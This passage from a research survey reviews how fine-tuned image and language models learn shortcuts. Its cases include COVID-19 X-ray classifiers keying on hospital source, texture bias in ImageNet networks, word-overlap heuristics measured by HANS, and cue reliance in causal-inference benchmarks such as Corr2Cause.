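DeGrave, Janizek and colleagues investigated the problem in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They trained several networks on data assembled in the same way as in the published papers (Allen School, 2021). The networks did well on held-out images from the same sources, but their accuracy fell by half on images from other hospitals. Maps of the most influential pixels often highlighted the corners of the image, the diaphragm and the letters that mark the patient's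 left or right side, sometimes instead of the lungs. The networks also used the patient's position as a cue.

Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues did a similar experiment with fine-tuning in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021). They cropped each image to the lungs to remove dates, letters and arrows around the edges. They then kept nearly all of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 fixed and trained new final layers to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia. In one version, the COVID-19 images came from Germany and the others from the United States, while in another, both sets came from the health system of Valencia, Spain.

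In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) compared a model trained on the public image collection COVIDx with one trained on images from a single American hospital group, Henry Ford Health. The Henry Ford images of patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals in the same months.

The table gives each model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random COVID-19 image above a random image without COVID-19. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

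| Study | Training images | Same sources | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Ahmed and colleagues | Germany and United States | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Ben Ahmed and colleagues | Valencia only | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Zhang and colleagues | COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.79 |

The first model ranked images from new hospitals worse than chance, so the cues it had learned tended to indicate the wrong class there. Cropping had not removed them. Zhang and colleagues suspected contrast and sharpness, which vary with the X-ray machine and its software. To check, they took normal X-rays from 2011 to 2016, altered the sharpness of half of them and trained a network to tell the two halves apart. That network could not have learned anything about COVID-19, yet it separated the two classes in COVIDx with an AUC of 0.84. A second network, trained on contrast,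 reached 0.81. Neither could separate the classes in the Henry Ford data much better than chance.

The Henry Ford model had the lowest score on its own sources and the highest on outside sources. In Waterbirds, the bird is a better cue than the background, so a network that learned only the bird would also score best on the ordinary test. In the X-ray data, the source of an image can predict its label better than any sign of disease, and a network that relies on the source then scores higher on the ordinary test. If every COVID-19 image comes from one source and every other image from another, the data can't be balanced for retraining, and the only remedy is to collect different data.

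In an earlier pneumonia study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, a network trained on images from two hospital systems had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those systems and 0.815 on images from a third. Ranking patients only by how common pneumonia was in their hospital system gave 0.861 on the first test, so a model could score well there just by recognizing the hospital system. External performance was significantly worse in only three of the study's five comparisons.

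### Texture or shape

Fine-tuning starts from the features that pre-training has made easy to extract, so it matters which ones ImageNet networks favour. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, argued that they favour texture. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, applies the same small filters across the whole picture. ResNet-50 is one.)

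Geirhos and colleagues used an algorithm that repaints one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 images with conflicting cues, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks sorted these into 16 categories. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9 percent of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1 percent of ResNet-50's. For the three other networks in the main comparison, the figure ranged from 17.2 to 42.9 percent.

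Texture alone may be enough for ImageNet. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels still ranked the right category in its top five for 70 percent of the pictures. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures classified by shape rather than texture 81 percent of the time, so the architecture can learn to use shape when the data require it.

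Fine-tuning could partly reverse the effect of training on repainted pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues report that a network trained on both ordinary and repainted pictures chose shape over texture 34.7 percent of the time. After fine-tuning on ordinary ImageNet, it chose shape 20.5 percent of the time, about as often as a network that had never seen a repainted picture. The fine-tuned network was still more accurate than the standard one on ordinary, distorted and stylised images, which suggests that it had kept better features and that its last layer gave more weight to texture.

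Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the conflict test:

- The "texture" in the images also carried colour and pieces of shape, such as parts of outlines.
- It covered the background as well as the object, so there was more of it than of the shape.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

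They removed one cue at a time instead. They cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the overall shape. Shuffling a 6-by-6 grid disrupted local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

| | Without overall shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
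|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP (trained on pictures with captions) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces the dependence. They also found that networks for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture, and networks for medical images more on colour.

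Their test has its own weakness, because it did not weaken the cues equally. They found that a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one in the test left about half of a picture's texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of its shape. Shuffling also creates sharp edges between the pieces, which could confuse a network. They acknowledge that their methods do not fully suppress a cue and can introduce such artefacts.

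The two experiments also measure different things. The conflict test shows which cue a network follows when two conflict, and the suppression test shows how much accuracy it loses when one cue is suppressed and the others remain. A network that has learned both texture and shape could follow texture in every conflict and still do well without it. The Waterbirds networks behaved much like this, scoring 73.8 percent with real backgrounds and 93.7 percent on grey. From the first test alone, someone might conclude that the network had learned the background instead of the bird, and from the second alone, that it had no shortcut. A single failed test shows that a model relies on the wrong cue under those conditions, but a second kind of test is needed to find out whether it has also learned the right one.

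### Vision language models

Newer models pre-trained on pictures and text still use background shortcuts after fine-tuning. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits a picture. Their test set has equal numbers of pictures from the four Waterbirds groups, so their averages are not comparable with the earlier ones. Without any training on Waterbirds, CLIP averaged 74.5 percent accuracy, with 51.3 percent in the worst group. Fine-tuning on the usual training data raised these to 87.5 and 73.9 percent. Fine-tuning on data in which every background matched the bird gave 63.1 and 18.7 percent, both lower than without fine-tuning.

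The choice of encoder, the part of the model that processes the picture, makes a large difference. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) reports that a simple classifier trained on CLIP's features scored 7.9 percent in the worst Waterbirds group with a ResNet-50 encoder and 65.9 percent with a larger transformer encoder. The averages differed much less, at 93.5 and 97.6 percent.

Zaazou and Thomas found that CLIP's representation of a scene is close to the sum of its representations of the object and the background, so any classifier trained on top of it can use the background. To prevent this, they add a training stage before the task, in which they paste each object onto many random backgrounds and train the encoder to give all the resulting pictures the same representation. A classifier trained on this encoder scored above 90 percent in the worst group even when every background in its own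 training data matched the object. The encoder had already learned to ignore the background, which the classifier could not have learned from that data.

Vision-language models that answer in text make similar mistakes. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 questions about photographs that GPT-4o had got wrong because of a misleading cue, such as an umbrella on a sunny day. Fifteen models, none newer than mid-2025, scored between 15 and 38 percent on these questions, below the 41 percent expected from guessing, and between 64 and 85 percent on ordinary ones. The scores on the 124 questions are low partly because the questions were chosen from those GPT-4o had failed.

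They then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on artificial pictures containing many of these misleading cues and tested it on kinds of cue absent from those pictures. Its accuracy rose from 35.2 to 78.4 percent. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had learned to look at the whole scene in general. The test covered only about 25 of the original questions, and performance on ordinary questions fell by 14 percent. Since every training picture contained a cue pointing to a wrong answer, the model may instead have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which would be another shortcut.

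## Language models that judge sentences by shared words

Fine-tuned language models take shortcuts too, and researchers have studied these most closely in natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch." Given the same premise, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" could be true or false, so its label is neutral.

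Most of the experiments use one of two large datasets, SNLI or MNLI. SNLI's premises come from photo captions. MNLI has about 393,000 training pairs, and its premises come from several genres of text. For both, paid online workers read each premise and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three answers.

### Clues in the hypothesis

The answer depends on how the two sentences are related, so someone who sees only the hypothesis should have to guess. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67 percent right on SNLI and about 53 percent on MNLI. Always choosing the most common answer would score about 35 percent.

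The workers had left clues, known as annotation artefacts. They often wrote contradictions by adding a word like "nobody" or "never", and neutral hypotheses by adding a reason or purpose. For entailments, they tended to replace a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". In SNLI even the word "cat" was a sign of contradiction, probably because so many photographs showed dogs. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the workers picked up some of these habits from the example of the dogs in the field, which appeared in the SNLI instructions.

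They then split the test pairs into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three leading models scored 87.6 percent on the easy MNLI pairs and 64.1 percent on the hard ones. The model had therefore learned more than the clues, but its overall score of 77 percent made it look better at the task than it was.

Deleting the easy pairs from the training data doesn't solve the problem. If every contradiction that contains "no" is removed, the remaining hypotheses with "no" are all neutral or entailed, so the word becomes a clue to those labels. Having a language model write the hypotheses doesn't solve it either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers that see only the hypothesis also do well on such data.

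Another clue is the overlap in words between the premise and the hypothesis. Workers often wrote an entailed hypothesis by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8 percent of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2 percent of other hypotheses.

### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether models had learned to rely on shared words. They defined three heuristics, each of which leads a model to answer "entailment":

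- **Word overlap:** every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise.
- **Subsequence:** the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise.
- **Constituent:** the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause.

In the MNLI training data, all three heuristics give the right answer more often than the wrong one. For word overlap, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the heuristic and 261 that contradict it. In about half of the 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could get those right by learning a separate shortcut about negation.

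Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 pairs generated from 30 sentence templates. The heuristics give the right answer for half of the pairs. The vocabulary makes every sentence plausible, so a model can't succeed by rejecting hypotheses that sound odd.

They fine-tuned the language model BERT on MNLI, and it scored 84 percent on the MNLI test set. The table gives its accuracy on HANS, where guessing would score 50 percent.

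| Heuristic | Pair for which it gives the wrong answer | BERT where it is right | BERT where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | The doctors visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctors. | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

BERT scored zero on pairs that only swap subject and object, such as the one about the doctors and the lawyer. Three older models without BERT's pre-training scored at most 11 percent on each misleading category.

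HANS is fairly hard for people too. Online workers averaged 76 percent and trained linguists 97 percent. But the workers did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs, so they were probably not using the heuristics.

BERT failed even though it probably had the grammatical information it needed. Earlier research had found that the same version of BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues conclude that BERT had this information but that MNLI provided too little training signal for using it in inference. Similarly, the Waterbirds networks could recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background.

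When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs built like those in HANS to the training data, BERT's accuracy rose to about 100 percent in every category. BERT might have just memorised the templates, so they repeated the experiment with some left out of training. It then got every subject-object swap right without having trained on any.

BERT did much worse on passive sentences. One template pairs "The authors were supported by the tourists" with "The tourists supported the authors", which it entails. BERT got all of these pairs right before the extra training, and all of them wrong when the extra data left this template out. The passive sentences that remained in the extra data were all non-entailments, so BERT may have replaced its old shortcut with a new one, that a passive premise means "not entailed".

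### One hundred fine-tuning runs

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs used the same pre-trained weights and the same data, and differed only in the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples.

| Test | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|
| New MNLI pairs | 83.6% | 84.8% |
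| HANS, misleading word overlap | 5% | 55% |
| – of which subject-object swaps | 0% | 66% |
| HANS, misleading subsequence | 1% | 14% |
| HANS, misleading constituent | 3% | 24% |

The 100 runs learned rules that agree on nearly all ordinary pairs but disagree on the rare pairs where shared words mislead, so the training data alone did not determine the rule. These misleading pairs make up less than 0.1 percent of the training data by the 2019 count. A model that got all of them wrong would lose less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy on a test drawn in the same way, so the training loss and the ordinary test barely distinguish the rules. Which rule a run learns then depends on its starting weights and the order of its examples.

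McCoy and colleagues attribute the variation to the loss's many local minima, which are weight settings that no small change can improve. Many of these minima fit the data equally well, and BERT's inductive bias is too weak to favour the ones that respect grammar. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later research found that the better and worse runs lie in separate basins, with a region of higher loss between them.

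Chance affected how much each run relied on shared words, but the data and the pre-training pushed all the runs in that direction. No run did well on misleading overlap, and every run did badly on the other two heuristics. The best run was not just guessing, because every run got at least 93 percent of the overlap pairs right when the answer was "entailment".

An arithmetic task shows the same problem without the complications of language. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 8B on 200 examples in which two numbers determine a third. Every example fits both the rule "add 2 to the first number" and the rule "subtract 2 from the second". For 17 and 5, the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3, and both answers are consistent with the training data. On test questions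 where the two rules give different answers, the fine-tuned model followed the first rule 65 percent of the time and the second 35 percent.

### Robustness lost in fine-tuning

BERT's results on HANS do not show whether fine-tuning created the reliance on shared words or failed to remove it. Finding out requires testing the model before fine-tuning. Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) did this in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* with RoBERTa-large, which is similar to BERT but had more pre-training. They wrote the premise as a question, followed by a gap and then the hypothesis, and compared the probabilities the model gave to "yes", "maybe" and "no" in the gap. This requires no new output layer, so the model can answer before any fine-tuning.

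They then fine-tuned it on up to 512 MNLI pairs for each answer. Accuracy on MNLI rose, but accuracy on HANS fell.

| RoBERTa-large | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 51.1% | 62.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.3% | 54.8% |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty for moving the weights | 82.7% | 60.2% |
| Fine-tuning with the first 18 layers fixed | 76.5% | 61.6% |

The average accuracy on HANS understates the change. Median accuracy fell below 10 percent on misleading word-overlap pairs and reached 100 percent on helpful ones. Three other pre-trained models also lost accuracy on HANS, ending at about 50 percent. The drop in accuracy depended more on the number of training examples than on the number of training steps.

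Utama and colleagues treat this as forgetting, so they keep the weights close to their pre-trained values by adding a penalty proportional to Σ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)² to the loss, where θ is the current weights and θ* the pre-trained ones. This recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy on HANS and lowered the MNLI score by 1.6 points. It also improved results on tests of shared words for two other datasets. Freezing the first 18 layers protected the HANS score slightly better but lowered the MNLI score much more, and freezing only 6 or 12 layers did not help.

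The original model was not very capable, however. It got only about half of the MNLI pairs right, and its 62.6 percent on HANS was not far above chance. It had some ability to resist misleading overlap, but no mature grasp of inference for fine-tuning to destroy.

RoBERTa-large lost robustness here without a new output layer, so the explanation by Kumar and colleagues, in which a badly placed new layer distorts good features, cannot be complete. A version with a new layer did somewhat worse, scoring 52.6 percent on HANS.

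### Learning from rare counterexamples

The same model did far better with much more fine-tuning data. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned several models on all of MNLI for up to 20 passes.

| Model | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pre-training | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% |
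| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% |

The large models have about three times as many weights as the base models, and RoBERTa was pre-trained on ten times as much text as BERT. Both the extra weights and the extra text improved performance on HANS.

Tu and colleagues trace the improvement to a few training examples. By their count, MNLI contains 727 non-entailed pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. When they removed the non-entailed pairs with the most overlap, most of the pre-trained models fell to about chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs did no harm. Pre-training made the models better at learning from rare counterexamples but did not give them the right rule in advance.

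This probably explains why RoBERTa-large scored 77.1 percent here but 54.8 percent in the experiment by Utama and colleagues. Their largest training sets had 1,536 pairs, which would include about three counterexamples at the rate of 727 in 393,000.

Longer training helped too. As with Waterbirds, the exceptions take longest to learn. Accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Stopping when MNLI accuracy levelled off would have produced a less robust model.

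The gains were largest for the kind of pair that the training data contained. About 85 percent of the 727 counterexamples involve word overlap without being subsequences or constituents. RoBERTa-base scored 88.5 percent on the word-overlap part of HANS, 70.0 percent on constituents and 63.9 percent on subsequences. PAWS tests whether two questions that share all or most of their words mean the same thing, and none of the models trained on ordinary question pairs scored above 43 percent on it. That training set had 247 counterexamples, but the differences in PAWS are subtler and probably harder to extract. Tu and colleagues conclude that the models do not extrapolate to patterns absent from the fine-tuning data.

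### Larger language models

Newer models still rely on shared words after fine-tuning on a small dataset, though less than BERT did. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned two models with about 8 billion weights on a small part of MNLI, using low-rank adapters. Llama 3.1 8B scored 92.0 percent on MNLI and 39.2 percent on the misleading HANS pairs, and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 92.8 and 45.1 percent. Both scores on the misleading pairs are well above BERT's 2019 average of 12 percent, but still below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Both models got over 99 percent right on pairs where the heuristics gave the right answer.

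They also trained the models with prompts that described a rule, making the right answer more likely when the prompt described the intended rule and less likely when it described the misleading one. The test prompts included neither description. In the arithmetic task, this raised accuracy to at least 96 percent whichever number they chose as the relevant one. On the misleading HANS pairs, accuracy was only 47.5 percent for Llama and 50.3 percent for Qwen. Describing the rule helped the models choose between two simple formulas, but it helped much less with a rule that depends on many details of grammar.

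Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion weights on 128 sentence pairs. The largest, OLMo2 32B, reached 98.0 percent on new SNLI pairs and 66.7 percent on HANS. They compared seven transfer tests over the course of training. After they controlled for accuracy on the dataset used for fine-tuning, models that did better on one test did not consistently do better on another. A model's HANS score is therefore weak evidence of how well it transfers in general.

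The training data still affect how much these models rely on word overlap. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, had one copy of Llama 2 7B write new training pairs for another. They expected this to strengthen the overlap heuristic, but it did not do so consistently. When they selected the pairs so that every entailment had full overlap and no other pair did, accuracy on pairs with misleading overlap fell towards zero.

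Efforts to remove the heuristic have had uneven results. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method that automatically searches a dataset for shortcuts and trains the model to rely on them less. The method raised BERT's accuracy on examples with misleading overlap from 9.5 to 54.3 percent. The standard deviation across three runs was 18.9 points, so the result still depended heavily on the random seed.

Some models now answer inference questions without being fine-tuned on them, and their scores also depend on clues in the data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted all the nouns from the sentences and measured how much of each model's above-chance accuracy remained. The models without fine-tuning kept 36 to 72 percent of it on MNLI, but only 14 to 29 percent on ANLI, whose hypotheses were written to fool earlier models. A fine-tuned RoBERTa also kept more on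 MNLI than on ANLI.

The models might have seen MNLI during pre-training and recognised the damaged sentences. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new pairs from text published after 1 September 2026. All eight large language models kept more of their accuracy on new pairs in the style of MNLI than on new pairs written to avoid its best-known clues. Memorisation can't explain that difference, because no model could have seen either set. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept about as much on ANLI as on MNLI (38 and 43 percent), but it answered only 400 questions from each task.

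## Language models taught to infer causes from correlations

Inferring causes from correlations is a better-defined task than natural language inference, where the right answer depends on so many details of grammar and meaning that nobody can write down everything a model ought to learn. If we know all the relevant variables, a few rules determine which causal claims follow from a set of correlations. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu et al., 2023) used these rules to build a dataset called Corr2Cause. Language models fine-tuned on it did very well on new examples, but much worse when the same questions were reworded or used different letters for the variables.

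### From correlations to causes

Suppose that eating junk food (A) and watching television (B) each correlate with obesity (C) but not with each other, and that no outside variable affects more than one of the three. A causal graph represents such a system by drawing an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects, without any loops. Here the graph needs an arrow between A and C and another between B and C, but none between A and B. There are four ways to draw it:

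- A → C → B
- A ← C ← B
- A ← C → B
- A → C ← B

In the first two graphs, A and B would correlate because one affects the other through C, and in the third because they share a cause. Only the fourth graph leaves them uncorrelated, so A must cause C. This makes C a collider, a common effect of two variables.

Now suppose that A and B do correlate, but are independent given C, meaning that among people with the same value of C, knowing A doesn't help predict B. Only the first three graphs have this property. The claim that A directly causes C is invalid, because it is true in only one of the three. These graphs form a Markov equivalence class, a set of graphs that imply the same correlations and independences. Observing more people can't show which of them is right, although an experiment could.

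A claim is valid in Corr2Cause if it is true of every graph in the equivalence class. This definition assumes faithfulness, which rules out cases where two effects cancel exactly and hide a correlation.

Jin and colleagues generated all 6,325 distinct graphs with two to six variables, which fall into 2,376 equivalence classes. For each class, a program wrote out the correlations in English, followed by a claim about two of the variables. The claim could be that one directly causes the other, that one indirectly causes the other, or that the two have a common cause or a common effect. The dataset has 207,972 items, and the claim is valid in 18.57 percent of them. About 95 percent of the items have six variables, so most are much longer than the example about obesity.

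### Scores without fine-tuning

Valid claims are even rarer in the test set, where a model could get 84.77 percent right by always answering "invalid". Jin and colleagues therefore use the F1 score. Precision, P, is the share of the claims a model accepts that are really valid, and recall, R, is the share of the valid claims that it accepts. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

which they multiply by 100. A model that always answers "invalid" has no recall and scores 0. One that always answers "valid" scores about 26, as an early version of GPT-3 did.

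GPT-4 scored 29.08 without fine-tuning on the task. It rejected every claim that one variable directly causes another. It accepted every valid claim about a common cause, but also most of the invalid ones. BART MNLI, an older model fine-tuned for natural language inference, scored highest of the 17 models, at 33.38.

Even a score of 33.38 is no evidence of causal inference, because a model could score that much without reading the correlations. The results for each kind of claim imply that about 32 percent of the test set's claims about a common effect were valid, compared with 16 percent for direct causes, 10 percent for common causes and 8 percent for indirect causes. A model that accepted every claim about a common effect and rejected all others would therefore score about 34. Its precision and recall would also be almost the same as BART MNLI's, so BART MNLI may have been doing roughly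 that.

### Fine-tuning and two changes of surface

Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned 17 models on the original version of the dataset, which had about 410,000 training items. This was twice as many as the current version has, because the original contained every claim twice, sometimes in different words. They tested each model on the ordinary test set and two altered versions of it. In the first, they reworded the claims. For example, "A directly causes B" became "A directly affects B". In the second, they kept the wording but renamed the variables by reversing the alphabet, so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X. The table gives F1 scores for some of the models.

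| Fine-tuned model | Ordinary test | Claims reworded | Variables renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI | 94.74 | 55.45 | 67.87 |
| GPT2-Large | 94.29 | 55.95 | 31.99 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.92 | 52.24 | 49.47 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 89.10 | 65.05 | 60.20 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 85.52 | 65.01 | 46.96 |
| BERT-Base | 69.29 | 61.13 | 35.20 |

RoBERTa-Large MNLI scored best of the 17 models on the ordinary test and second worst on reworded claims, but it handled renaming best. As with the transfer tests Boglioni and colleagues compared, doing well on one test did little to predict doing well on another.

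The ordinary test may also have been slightly too easy, because the dataset contained duplicates. For example, "A directly causes B" appeared once as a claim about A's effects and again as a claim about B's causes. Some of these duplicates fell into different parts of the dataset, so a model could have got them right by memorisation.

Jin and colleagues chose the two changes after searching the data for short phrases that tended to occur with one answer. The ten phrases most strongly associated with an answer were all associated with "invalid", and all came from the sentences used for indirect causes. Some were general, such as "a cause for" and "a direct one", while others included a variable, such as "for D" and "for E". Rewording removes the general phrases, and renaming the variables removes the ones with particular letters.

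The errors RoBERTa-Large MNLI made after renaming fit this explanation. On the ordinary test, the model accepted at least 94 percent of the valid claims about indirect causes. After renaming, it accepted only 30 percent of those in one wording and 18 percent of those in the other, although most of the claims it accepted were still valid. The phrases that point to "invalid" were still there, and the model may have relied on them when the letters were unfamiliar.

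These phrases can't explain all of the original score, because a model that looked only at the claim could hardly reach 94.74. The fine-tuned models must also have used the correlations, but they seem to have done so in a way that depended on the particular letters and sentences in the training data. The dataset may have encouraged this, since the program that built it allowed arrows only from earlier variables to later ones. If the letters kept that order, a model could have used the alphabet to tell causes from effects, and renaming the variables would have reversed the cue.

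Neither the rewording nor the renaming required new causal reasoning. Each kind of claim had only one wording in the training data, so a model that had learned the rules might still have failed to recognise a new wording, much as Lin and colleagues found with fixed instructions. Failure after renaming is stronger evidence of a shortcut, because the letters have no meaning and anyone who knew the rules could ignore the change. After renaming, GPT2-Large did no better than a model that ignored the correlations. RoBERTa-Large MNLI scored twice as high, so some of what it had learned carried over.

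### Training on a single rule

Corr2Cause requires a model to apply several rules at once, with only the final answer to learn from. In *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tried teaching one rule at a time, starting with transitivity: if X causes Y and Y causes Z, then X causes Z. A training example lists a graph's arrows followed by a question, such as "X causes Y. Y causes Z. Does X cause Z?", and gives the answer, "Yes".

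They trained a small transformer with 67 million weights on about 175,000 of these examples. It had no pre-training, so it could not have been exposed to the rule before. All the training graphs were chains of three to six variables, with names of one to three characters. In one training set, every arrow pointed forward along the chain. In a more varied set, about a quarter of the chains had some arrows reversed at random, as in X → Y ← Z.

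The table compares the two training sets, using the same method of encoding word positions for both. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Test | Forward chains only | Varied chains | GPT-4, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward chains of 15 variables | 79% | 78% | 89% |
| Chains of 15, some arrows reversed | 55% | 71% | 86% |
| Chains of 6, all arrows reversed | 20% | 98% | 92% |
| Branching graphs of 12 variables | 62% | 68% | 86% |
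| Forward chains of 9, longer names | 62% | 48% | 100% |

Both models could handle forward chains more than twice as long as any they had trained on. They could have done this by learning the rule, but a shortcut would work just as well, because a variable mentioned earlier in a forward chain always causes the ones mentioned later, however long the chain is.

The model trained only on forward chains probably used order of mention as a shortcut. When all the arrows in a six-variable chain are reversed and the list begins "Y causes X. Z causes Y.", order of mention gives the right answer for only one of the 15 pairs of variables. The model scored 20 percent, far below chance. With varied training, which made order of mention a less reliable cue, it scored 98 percent.

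That 98 percent is less impressive than it looks, because the training data may have included fully reversed chains. Vashishtha and colleagues describe these chains as absent from training, but they also count about 12,000 of them in another version of the varied set. Reversing arrows at random will sometimes reverse every arrow in a chain, especially a short one. The branching graphs are a fairer test because the training data contained only chains. The model trained on varied chains scored 88 percent on branching graphs with five variables and 68 percent on those with twelve, so it could apply the rule to new structures but became less reliable as they grew.

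With longer names, of eight to ten characters, the same model did no better than chance, even on chains of three. A version without position encoding scored 100 percent on chains of three and 69 percent on chains of nine. Training on varied graphs did not teach the model to ignore names, and how well it handled new names depended largely on its position encoding.

The second rule was d-separation, which determines from a graph whether two variables are independent given certain others. For this rule, Vashishtha and colleagues also fine-tuned a pre-trained model, Llama 3.1 8B, using a low-rank adapter. Its accuracy rose from 51 to 95 percent on chains of seven variables, from 51 to 66 percent on chains of 14, and from 48 to 67 percent on branching graphs of 12. It also rose from 33 to 50 percent on another benchmark's multiple-choice questions about d-separation, although the model had been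 fine-tuned only on yes-or-no questions.

The benefit for Corr2Cause was small. Llama's F1 score was 18 before fine-tuning, 20 after training on d-separation and 37 after training on transitivity. The last score is higher than GPT-4's 29, but not much higher than the 34 that a model could get without reading the correlations. The small gain from d-separation is also surprising, because working out a graph from its independences depends on that rule. Being able to apply the rule to a given graph does not seem to be enough to work backwards to the graph.

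### Three levels of causal query

A stricter test of causal understanding is to train a model on one kind of causal question and test it on another. Causal questions fall into three levels. Take a barometer, whose needle drops before a storm:

- **Association:** if we see the needle drop, how likely is a storm?
- **Intervention:** if we push the needle down ourselves, how likely is a storm?
- **Counterfactual:** the needle dropped and a storm came; would it still have come if we had held the needle up?

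A drop in a barometer's needle tells us that a storm is more likely, but pushing the needle down doesn't affect the weather. In a causal graph, an intervention removes the arrows into the variable we set, because its usual causes no longer determine its value. A counterfactual requires reasoning about both observations and interventions. We first use what happened to infer the likely weather, then change the needle while keeping the weather the same.

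In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with about 3, 7 and 32 billion weights on 8,000 questions from a single level. Each question gave a graph of ten yes-or-no variables with all the necessary probabilities, then asked for the probability of each value of one variable. An answer counted as correct if it was within 0.01 of the true value. The test questions came from graphs not in the training data, and the main results leave out questions where the observation or intervention made no measurable difference.

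The model had to choose the right calculation and carry it out, mostly by summing over the possible values of the other variables. Unlike in Corr2Cause, it did not have to discover the graph.

In RL fine-tuning, the model wrote out its reasoning and was rewarded mainly for a correct final answer. In SFT, it learned to give the answer without any reasoning. Researchers dispute which method generalises better, but this study compares them unevenly because only the RL models could work through the problem. Lu and colleagues therefore added a version of SFT for the 7B model. They had the original model try each training problem 32 times, then fine-tuned it on the attempts that reached the right answer.

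The table gives the accuracy of the 7B model. Before fine-tuning, with reasoning, it correctly answered 51.0 percent of the intervention questions and 18.6 percent of the association questions.

| Trained on | Tested on | SFT, answer only | SFT with reasoning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Intervention | 58.2% | 75.8% | 90.4% |
| Association | Intervention | 60.7% | 70.2% | 87.5% |
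| Counterfactual | Intervention | 60.1% | 75.8% | 86.3% |
| Association | Association | 40.4% | 40.4% | 57.4% |
| Intervention | Association | 34.7% | 42.1% | 39.7% |
| Counterfactual | Association | 24.0% | 31.0% | 40.9% |

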